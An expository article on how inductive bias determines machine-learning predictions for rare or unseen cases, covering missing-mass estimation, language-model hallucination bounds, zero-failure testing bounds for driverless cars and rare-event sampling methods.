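# Inductive bias and generalisation when rare cases are missing from training data

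## Learning from samples: the terms and the safety concern

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. In supervised learning, its most common form, a developer collects inputs together with the correct answer for each, and a learning method searches for a function that turns the inputs into the answers. The function is useful only if it also gives good answers for inputs the developer never collected, an ability called generalisation. Some kinds of input, called rare cases, are so improbable that even a large collection may contain few or no examples of them. What the function outputs for rare cases depends on assumptions in the learning method, which are called its inductive bias. Harmful outcomes often occur in rare or unexpected conditions, so anyone who wants to call a learned system safe has to ask what it does in those conditions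 and why it should be expected to be right.

### Samples, loss and risk

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2017) describes a project at IBM to predict which of the company's employees would resign within the next six months. The input, $x$, was one employee's personnel and pay records. The label, $y$, was whether that employee actually resigned or stayed. A function $h$ takes $x$ and returns a predicted label, $h(x)$.

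Statisticians assume that the records come from a true distribution, which determines how probable each combination of input and label is. They write its density as $f(x,y)$, and examples are rare where the density is low. Nobody can observe this distribution directly. The developer has only a training set of $m$ pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_m,y_m)$, and the standard theory assumes that each pair is drawn independently from the true distribution.

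A loss function $L$ puts a number on each mistake. For a yes-or-no prediction it is usually 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a numerical prediction it is often the squared difference between the predicted and the true value. The risk of a function is its expected loss under the true distribution:

$$R(h)=\int_{\mathcal X}\int_{\mathcal Y} L(h(x),y)\,f(x,y)\,dy\,dx$$

In words: take the loss for every possible input and label, weight it by how probable that combination is, and add everything up. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is simply the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Because $f$ is unknown, nobody can compute this integral. Learning methods work instead with the empirical risk, the average loss over the training set:

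$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Every learning method searches only some of the conceivable functions. The set of functions it can return is its hypothesis class, $\mathcal H$. The IBM team used decision trees, which sort employees by a sequence of simple questions about their records, so their hypothesis class contained only such trees.

The case for minimising the empirical risk in place of the true risk rests on a law of large numbers. As Varshney (2016) recounts in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, the empirical risk converges to the true risk for all functions in the class at once as $m$ grows. This holds only if the class is not too rich. When $m$ is small compared with the complexity of the class, a function can do well on the training set and badly elsewhere. Developers therefore hold out part of their data as a test set, which they don't use for training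 or for choosing between candidate functions, and report the accuracy on it as a forecast of accuracy in use. The forecast is a sound estimate of average accuracy, but the test set normally comes from the same source as the training set, so it tends to contain few or no examples of the cases that are rare or missing in the training set.

### Inductive bias and its sources

In 1980 Tom Mitchell gave the standard early definition of bias in machine learning, which Gordon and desJardins quote as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ..." The term is neutral and has nothing to do with prejudice. A method could not generalise without such a basis, since many functions agree on every training example and differ everywhere else. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method return one of those functions rather than another.

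According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation together determine a modern system's inductive bias.

A neural network is a function made of many simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Its architecture is the layout of those units and their connections. The main example in Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is the convolutional network, a common design for images. Its designers start from a general network, remove most of the connections and make the remaining ones share parameters, so that the same small pattern detector runs over every part of the image. An object that moves across the image then produces the same response in a different place. This builds in the assumption that what an object is does not depend on where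 it appears.

Much smaller changes of architecture matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the activation functions of small language models, the simple curves that units apply to the numbers passing through them. They tuned two of these curves to one dataset, froze them, and used them to train new models from scratch, so only 128 numbers carried over. Across more than 6,000 models, curves tuned to a dataset improved results on all seven datasets, while most curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. The experiment is evidence that architecture shapes what a network learns easily. It leaves open what happens on rare inputs, because the models were small (40 to 120 million parameters) and the scores are averages over familiar kinds of text.

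The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. In a neural network, many different parameter settings reach a similarly low loss, and which of them training arrives at depends partly on the path the optimiser takes. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared three optimisers by training a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one parameter affects the others, produced more compact internal representations than the other two, even from an identical starting point, and the resulting network forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proof. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports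 a finding from financial data that is more directly relevant to rare cases. The choice of optimiser can decide which near-optimal function training produces, even when the test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Wilson's illustration is a polynomial $w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2+\dots$ with many terms, for which training minimises

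$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

so that a coefficient costs more the higher the power of $x$ it belongs to. Suppose the training points lie on a straight line. With enough terms, countless settings of the coefficients pass through every point, and some of them swing wildly between the points or beyond them. The penalty selects the straight line. The curved alternatives remain in the hypothesis class, and the method would return one if the data called for it. Wilson calls this a soft bias, in contrast to a restriction that removes functions from the class altogether.

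A developer can also work on the data through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated photographs with their labels unchanged. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts this as inductive bias because the developer has to know which alterations are legitimate. Rotating a photograph of a cat leaves its label correct, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Augmentation doesn't guarantee that the trained network treats all rotations alike. A developer can instead constrain the layers so that the symmetry holds whatever parameters the network learns. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) notes that theoretical results on whether augmentation achieves the same were long confined to simpler, mostly linear models.

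Finally, inductive bias can come from pretraining, in which a network learns from one large body of data before it is fine-tuned on a smaller set for the task at hand. The pretrained parameters bias what the network learns during fine-tuning. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that suitable starting parameters, obtained by training on many related tasks, reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes eliminated them. All the architectures failed badly on tasks far outside that earlier training, so a bias learned from data is only as broad as that data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the relative scale of the initial parameters in different layers also affects the bias, by shifting the balance between relying on pretrained features and preferring solutions that use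 few features.

### Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety

Varshney's 2016 paper applies a definition of safety from general engineering to machine learning, and his later paper with Alemzadeh develops it. Under this definition, safety means minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a poor film recommendation is not a safety matter.

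Risk and epistemic uncertainty differ in what is known. Someone who bets on a fair die does not know which face will come up but knows the probability of each, and can calculate the expected loss. That is risk. If the die may be loaded in some unknown way, the probabilities themselves are missing, and the lack is one that more knowledge could in principle repair. That is epistemic uncertainty. (In machine learning "risk" means expected loss, and in safety engineering it means the expected cost of harm. The two coincide only when the loss function measures human cost.)

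Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. A Bayesian statistician would assign probabilities to the candidate functions before seeing any data, which is called a prior, and would report a probability for the rare case like any other. Most of the practical concern remains, because where there are no examples, the reported probability depends heavily on the prior, which is itself an inductive bias.

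Minimising empirical risk addresses the risk part of the definition. Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why it can fail to address the uncertainty part, which call for different remedies.

Distribution shift occurs when the training data comes from a different distribution than the data the system handles in use. In the IBM project, some features predicted resignation well only because staff from an acquired company were contractually bound to stay for a fixed period. That pattern would not hold in later years.

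Even the best possible function can, by chance, have a high error rate in use. The low error rate in the theory is an average over very many decisions, but a real system may make only a few. A function with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 9.6 per cent chance of making at least one mistake on ten patients, and one mistake in ten is an error rate of 10 per cent.

Rare cases remain a concern even when the data come from exactly the right distribution, no matter how many decisions the system makes. Large parts of the space of inputs and labels can still have no training samples because the probability density there is small. Varshney and Alemzadeh write that the learned function in such a region will be "completely dependent on an inductive bias", which could introduce a safety hazard. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council, Varshney said that the algorithm has to "fill in things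 there without any information". The resignation data included a near example, an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the records. The team sent such samples to a person for inspection.

"Completely" may be too strong, depending on what one can assume about how the unseen region relates to the rest. The paper also places the bias in the hypothesis class, which leaves out other sources listed above. An optimiser or a penalty can determine the prediction for a rare case while the class stays the same. Neither point removes the hazard. A prediction that depends on a bias can still be right, because the bias may suit the rare case, but the sample offers no direct check on whether it does.

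How much this matters depends on the application. Varshney's first paper contrasts consequential decisions, such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, with large-scale, low-stakes ones, such as choosing the top news story on a web page. A news site can learn from billions of clicks and try out variations freely, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty. But a large dataset is not always enough. The later paper adds machines that act in the physical world, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which face too many possible outcomes for training samples to achieve "even mild coverage" of them.

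### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Suppose one kind of input turns up once in 100,000 cases and a classifier always gets it wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, for example from 99.000 to 98.999 per cent, a difference that disappears with rounding. Over a million decisions, the classifier would make about ten errors on the rare input and some ten thousand on other inputs.

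The figure is the same whether each of the ten errors causes a nuisance or a death. An ordinary loss function compares only the predicted label with the true one, so the loss does not depend on which input was misclassified. In Varshney's example of a spam filter, losing an urgent message from one's boss counts as much as losing a trivial one. If an ordinary error causes one unit of harm and an error on the rare case causes a million, the ordinary errors, at a rate of 1 per cent, contribute an expected 0.01 units per decision. The rare-case errors contribute 10 units, though they make up only a thousandth of a percentage point of the error rate.

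A loss function that counted harm to people would reflect this in the true risk, but not in the empirical risk of a sample without the rare case. Empirical risk sums only over the inputs in the sample, so a missing input adds nothing to it, however much harm an error there would do. Two functions that differ only in the unseen region therefore have the same empirical risk. For this reason, Varshney and Alemzadeh consider alternatives to minimising average loss, such as training against the worst of several plausible distributions, and warn against trusting a classifier's usual confidence signals where it had no examples.

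## How many rare cases a sample misses, and how much testing would find them

Take again an input that turns up once in 100,000 cases. Whether a training set contains it is partly a matter of luck and partly a matter of size. If a single draw produces the case with probability $p$, it fails to produce it with probability $1-p$. When the draws are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all $n$ draws miss the case is

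$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. A training set of 10,000 examples misses the input with a probability of about 90 per cent, one of 100,000 examples with about 37 per cent, and one of 300,000 with about 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs $3/p$ examples to be 95 per cent sure of having at least one example of a given rare case.

A system in use may face thousands of different rare cases, each with its own small probability. For most purposes, the total probability of the cases missing from the sample matters more than whether any particular case is missing.

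### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

The total probability of all kinds of input absent from the sample is called the missing mass. If kind $j$ has probability $p_j$, the missing mass is

$$M_0=\sum_{j\ \text{absent}}p_j .$$

The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds absent from a sample, which is also the probability that the next draw will belong to a kind not yet seen (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026). *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

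It may seem impossible to estimate the probability of things that left no trace in the data. The Good–Turing estimate does it with the kinds that occur exactly once, called singletons. If $\Phi_1$ is their number, the estimate is

$$\widehat M_0=\frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

This works because each example can be treated as a new draw after the other $n-1$. It would have been new exactly when no other example is of the same kind, which makes it a singleton. The share of examples that would have been new is therefore $\Phi_1/n$, which estimates the missing mass after $n-1$ draws. One further draw changes the missing mass very little, and the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes.

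Suppose a developer collects a million samples. There are 1,000 rare kinds of event, each with a probability of one in a million, and all other kinds are common enough to appear many times. Each rare kind is absent with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.368$, so about 368 kinds are unseen. The missing mass is therefore about 0.00037, which means that roughly one new input in 2,700 will belong to an unseen kind. The probability that a rare kind appears exactly once is $10^6\times10^{-6}\times(1-10^{-6})^{999{,}999}$, which is also about 0.368. The developer therefore finds about 368 singletons and can divide that count by a million to estimate the missing mass, which again gives about 0.00037.

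The related Good–Toulmin formula estimates how many new kinds a further sample would reveal. For a second sample as large as the first, the estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Here that gives $368-184+61-15+3\approx233$ new kinds, so doubling the dataset would still leave about 135 of the 1,000 kinds unseen.

In this example the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 7 per cent of its value, because hundreds of singletons contribute to it. The general guarantee is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* puts the worst-case mean squared error between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. At a million samples, that means an error of about 0.0008, twice the missing mass in the example.

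The Good–Turing estimate can also fail altogether when the missing mass is very small. Suppose that only one kind is rare, with a probability of one in a million. A million samples miss it 37 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then zero because there are no singletons. An estimate of zero is therefore little reassurance to a developer worried about a single catastrophic event. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the missing mass has a small relative error for every distribution, so some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable.

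Even an accurate estimate of the missing mass gives only the total probability of all unseen events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the many published results on missing mass do not cover the probability of each unseen event. The total also does not show which kinds of event are missing or how harmful they are, so a missing mass of 0.00037 might consist of unusual cloud formations or of children running into the road.

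The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If every distinct photograph is its own kind, all the examples are singletons and the missing mass is 1, which is correct but useless. If the only kinds are day and night, the estimate is zero. Someone has to choose a classification fine enough to separate the inputs on which the system might behave differently, but no such classification exists yet for hazards nobody has thought of.

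### Cases missing because of how the data are collected

All of this assumes that the sample comes from the distribution in which the system will be used. A company that records driving only in Arizona will collect almost no snow, however many miles it records. If the chance of sampling snow is zero, the chance that a sample of size $n$ contains no snow is $(1-0)^n=1$ for every $n$. The Good–Turing estimate describes the missing mass of driving in Arizona, which may be tiny even if snow makes up 5 per cent of the driving in the places where the company later sells the car. Records that leave out accidents have the same problem.

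Collecting more data in the same way will eventually supply a case that is missing by chance, but a case that the collection method excludes will stay missing until someone changes the method. Researchers can't tell from the number of singletons (cases seen exactly once) whether the method needs changing.

### Long tails and learning from single examples

The rare kinds in the worked example together had only a thousandth of the total probability. Image and text data often have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share. In the standard model, the Zipf distribution, the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$.

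*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples. About 17 per cent of the samples are singletons, so the missing mass is also about 17 per cent. By direct calculation from the Zipf formula, roughly 37,000 of the kinds are absent. Feldman's kinds are subpopulations within a class, and they need not match any category that a person would name. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and whether the bird is in foliage or in the sky.

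Feldman wanted to explain why neural networks that do well on new data also fit nearly every training example, including outliers and some wrong labels. Older theory treated such fitting as a sign that a method had learned noise. A learner may have only one example of some kind and be unable to work out its label from the rest of the data. Fitting that label gains almost nothing if the kind is an extreme outlier that will practically never return, but it improves later predictions if the kind is merely atypical, with a frequency around $1/n$, and will come up again. The learner cannot tell from one example which kind it has. Since kinds with frequencies around $1/n$ together make up a large share of a long-tailed distribution, the learner has to fit the outliers too in order to get the atypical ones right.

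The formal result, in its simplest version, is

$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E[\text{number of singletons not fitted}].$$

The factor $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the sample. In the Zipf example it is about $0.47/n$, and Feldman calculates that a method which does not fit these singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy in a task with ten classes. Even the best method has an error of about 15 per cent, because 17 per cent of inputs (the missing mass) belong to kinds with no example in the sample, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten.

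The argument holds only if the learner cannot predict a kind's label from other kinds. Where a shared pattern covers them, losing one example has little effect on accuracy. Feldman supports the theory with results from differentially private training, which limits the influence any one example can have on the trained model. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, private training reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 per cent for the same model without the restriction. The gap fits the theory, but private training also adds noise, which could also have contributed to it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports later support from experiments on images and language, but states that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

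The result offers limited reassurance about safety, because it gives a reason to fit single examples only for kinds with frequencies near $1/n$. A hazard far rarer than that counts as an outlier, and a method that ignored its one example would lose almost no accuracy. The result also doesn't help with kinds that have no example in the sample, since there is nothing to fit.

### Errors of fact in language models

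In language models, the number of singletons predicts the rate of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. These models learn the distribution of text from a large collection, and they sometimes hallucinate when they generate new text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where. No rule determines such a fact, so a model cannot use the facts in its training data to work out one that is missing.

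They assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the statements it generates with a given probability are about that common in real text. If a fifth of the facts in new text are absent from the training data, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output will be statements absent from that data. Far more of these possible statements are false than true, and the data give no way to tell which are which, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least close to the Good–Turing estimate, even if the training data contain no errors.

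Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and let $W$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{error rate}+\delta\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

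For birthdays, $W$ is 364, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If there are a billion examples and 20 per cent of them are singletons, the two fractions add up to about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model must give false birthdays at least 19 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the second fraction alone is 12 percentage points, so the lower bound is much weaker.

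A model's error rate can fall below the bound if the model is not calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and further training after the initial stage can move a model in that direction. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested both parts of the theory in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the collection, made the models less calibrated and halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

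The bound applies only to facts without a pattern. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as $572<120{,}523$, because a model that has learned the rule can judge comparisons that were not in its training data. They also expect references to published articles to appear several times in a large collection, so missing mass does not explain why models invent references. Builders of text collections remove duplicates, which can turn a widely repeated fact into a singleton, so the number of singletons partly depends on how the data were cleaned.

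### What a run without failures can establish

A developer may not know which cases the training data missed and still hope to find out by testing how often the finished system fails. The formula from the start of this section applies again, because a test without failures is a sample from which failures are absent. If the system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

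$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials would be less than 5 per cent. So a thousand trials without a failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the system fails less than three times in a thousand, but they are too few to support a claim of one in a million.

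Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The requirement is much lighter for more common events, as the same bound shows:

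| Failure rate to rule out | Exposure needed without any such failure |
|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A single death during the test raises the bound from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, and the company would then need about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate takes even more driving than bounding it. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer tests, because deaths would be rarer.

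The last row of the table is the usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so even 1,000 aircraft flying without a pause would need more than three centuries. Two papers from 1993 made the case against relying on tests for software at this level: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A short Bayesian calculation gives a sense of the difficulty. Suppose that someone initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and then watches a system run for $t$ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without one is

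$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac12 .$$

A different prior would give a different answer, but a clean record alone rarely justifies confidence over periods much longer than the record.

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the trials resemble actual use and the system stays the same throughout. If a software update changes the system between trials, applying the earlier results to the new version requires an argument that the update made nothing worse. Generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between training and true error for a whole hypothesis class, also concern average risk under one fixed distribution.

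### The mileage of driverless cars

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, has since come close to their figure of 275 million. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Three months earlier it had reported 220 million.

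The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. It reports 841 (82 per cent) fewer crashes with injuries and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse. The first two numbers imply about 185 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance alone. Serious crashes are rarer, so the 95 per cent figure is less precise.

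At the 2013 rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. The national rate is also a poor basis for comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the 275 million miles are free of deaths, so driving that far is not enough by itself.

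The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers across four cities, although the rate in Austin was higher than the human one. The study is smaller and older than the company's analysis and counts a different kind of crash, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but both indicate lower crash rates than those of human drivers.

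This is strong evidence about common kinds of harm on the roads where the cars drive, which are all urban and mapped in advance by the company (Quartz, 2026). Like the Arizona dataset, the record has no data on snowstorms on unmapped mountain roads. Even in the cities, most kinds of event that happen once in a billion miles will not appear in 270 million miles of driving.

### Estimating rare failure rates with fewer trials

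Most miles of ordinary driving contain nothing dangerous, so they contribute little to an estimate of how often a car fails in dangerous situations. Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity", in which the data contain less useful information as safety-critical events become rarer. Estimating a failure probability $P$ to within about 10 per cent by direct sampling requires around 100 failures, and therefore about $100/P$ trials. If the probability is one in 100,000, that is ten million trials. Engineers have developed methods that need far fewer, but these require some knowledge of where the failures are.

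Importance sampling draws the test inputs from a different distribution, $q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the difference afterwards. If $f(x)$ is the probability of an input in actual use, the estimate is

$$\widehat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\ \text{fails}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in thick fog in one of every 10,000 driving situations. A tester simulates 1,000 such situations, and the car fails in 20 of them. The contribution to the overall failure rate is $0.02\times0.0001$, or two in a million. Direct sampling would have needed about ten million situations to find that many failures.

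The saving requires that the tester know how common the fog situations are in actual use and that $q$ cover every region where failures occur. If the car also fails in low sun on wet roads and the tester never simulates those conditions, the estimate leaves those failures out, and the tester can't detect the omission from the results.

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for over two decades, approaches the failures in stages. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure. The method draws a first batch of inputs and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. From these it generates a new batch by small random changes, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the threshold, and again keeps the top tenth. It continues until the threshold reaches the failure level. If $F_1\supset F_2\supset\dots\supset F_L$ are the successively smaller sets of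 inputs, the last being the failures, then

$$P(F_L)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L\mid F_{L-1}).$$

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five stages, each with a probability of one tenth, together reach a probability of one in 100,000. With 20,000 inputs per stage, this takes 100,000 trials instead of ten million.

The method depends on a good score, because it discards an input on the way to failure if that input's score is low. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) looked for extreme heat waves in a climate model, using a related method that duplicates promising simulations and terminates the others. The standard score was the current temperature, which is a poor guide to a heat wave weeks later. With this score, the estimated intensity stopped rising for events rarer than about once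 in 100 years, which falsely suggested an upper limit on how hot a heat wave can get.

When Lancelin and colleagues instead used forecasts from a machine-learned weather model as the score, 400 simulations gave accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years and reduced the computation needed by up to a factor of about 100. They could check this only because their climate model needs little enough computation to run 50,000 times directly. The estimates describe heat waves in that model, and they leave open how faithfully it represents rare events in the real climate.

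Learned systems often have no obvious score for how close an input is to causing a failure. Wang and colleagues build one from data. A neural network turns each input into a point in a space where known failures lie apart from normal inputs, and the score measures how close a new point is to the failures. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding random disturbances and counting how often a classifier changed its answer. They used a million disturbances per image to establish the correct rate, which averaged about 0.0040 over 100 test images. The conventional method gave an average of 0.0096, more than twice the correct rate. The best five versions of the new score gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403, with typical errors 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional method's.

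That is a large gain in accuracy, but the target was easy because one in 250 is not rare, and the new method used about one and a half times as many trials as the conventional one, not counting preparation. The accompanying theorem guarantees, at 95 per cent confidence, that the estimate is at most 20 times too high, but it sets no limit on how far the estimate may be too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method also needs labelled examples of failure to begin with. If a classifier fails in a way that nobody has recorded, the inputs involved may lie far from every known failure, get low scores and be dropped at the first stage.

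## Why the data alone cannot fix the answer in unseen cases

From the missing mass a developer can learn how often a system will meet kinds of input that its training sample lacks, but not what the right output for them is. The reason for thinking that the sample cannot supply the right output either is a short argument:

1. The sample contains no examples from the unseen region.
2. Functions that agree on every example in the sample can disagree in the unseen region.
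3. The learner receives nothing besides the sample that could select one of these functions.
4. It returns one of them all the same, so its inductive bias makes the choice.

The conclusion follows from the definition of inductive bias once the premises are in place, but the premises themselves need more care.

### Three voters and two missing rows

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, give an example small enough to write out in full. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and the learner has to predict the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Six of the eight possible combinations therefore appear and two do not. Each missing row could have either label, so four functions fit the data:

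| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | In training? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

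All four functions copy voter 3 when voters 1 and 2 disagree, and return +1 when voters 1 and 2 both vote +1. They differ only when voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. Function A (the true majority) then returns −1, B copies voter 3, C returns +1, and D returns the opposite of voter 3.

Some of the alternatives are sensible rules. B would be correct if voter 3 were a chair whose decision stands unless both others vote +1. C would be correct if the label meant "no further review needed" and two agreeing reviewers were enough to close a case, whichever way they voted.

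Suppose the learner returns A. It is right on both missing rows if the truth is A, on one if the truth is B or D, and on neither if the truth is C. Averaged over the four possibilities, it gets one of the two rows right. This average is the same whichever function the learner returns, and tossing a coin for each row would give the same average.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, generalise the count to $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible labels and $m$ observed inputs. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations, and for any unobserved input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them assign each of the $k$ labels. For the voters this gives $2^{8-6}=4$ functions, two for each label. With thirty yes-or-no features there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs. A million different training examples would leave more than 99.9% of them unobserved,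 so an enormous number of functions would still fit.

### What data elsewhere can settle

Almost every input a classifier receives in use is missing from its training set, including inputs of common kinds. Two photographs are hardly ever identical, for example, yet good classifiers label most new photographs correctly. The training data alone doesn't fix the answer for any of these new inputs, common or rare, so the classifier relies on its inductive bias. A developer can check whether that bias works for common kinds of input by testing the classifier on fresh examples, but can't do so for a kind with no examples.

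Functions that fit the sample may disagree on unseen cases, depending on which functions the learner can return. In the voter example, four functions fit the sample because the hypothesis class contained all 256 functions of three votes. A smaller class may contain only one function that fits.

Suppose a learner has to predict a car's braking distance from its speed and has two measurements, 10 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20. If it can return only straight lines, the two points give the line $d=3v-20$, which predicts 100 metres at a speed of 40. If it can return only curves of the form $d=cv^2$, the data give $c=0.1$ and a prediction of 160 metres. In each case, the restriction and the measurements together determine the prediction, even at a speed far outside the measured range. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the straight line's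 prediction is about 60 metres too short.

Assumptions can fill in the voter table in the same way. If the voters are interchangeable, only the number of +1 votes matters. The training rows with a single +1 vote are labelled −1, so the missing row with a single +1 vote must be −1 too. This assumption doesn't determine the row with no +1 votes, so A and D both remain possible. Abbe and colleagues point out that if every voter switches sides, the result of a majority vote switches too. A learner restricted instead to functions with this symmetry can work out both missing rows from the first two rows of the table, which leaves only A.

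The training data give such a learner some support, because the other four rows form two reversed pairs and both pairs obey the symmetry. But B, C and D agree with A on those four rows, so they also obey the symmetry there, and each breaks it in the unseen cases.

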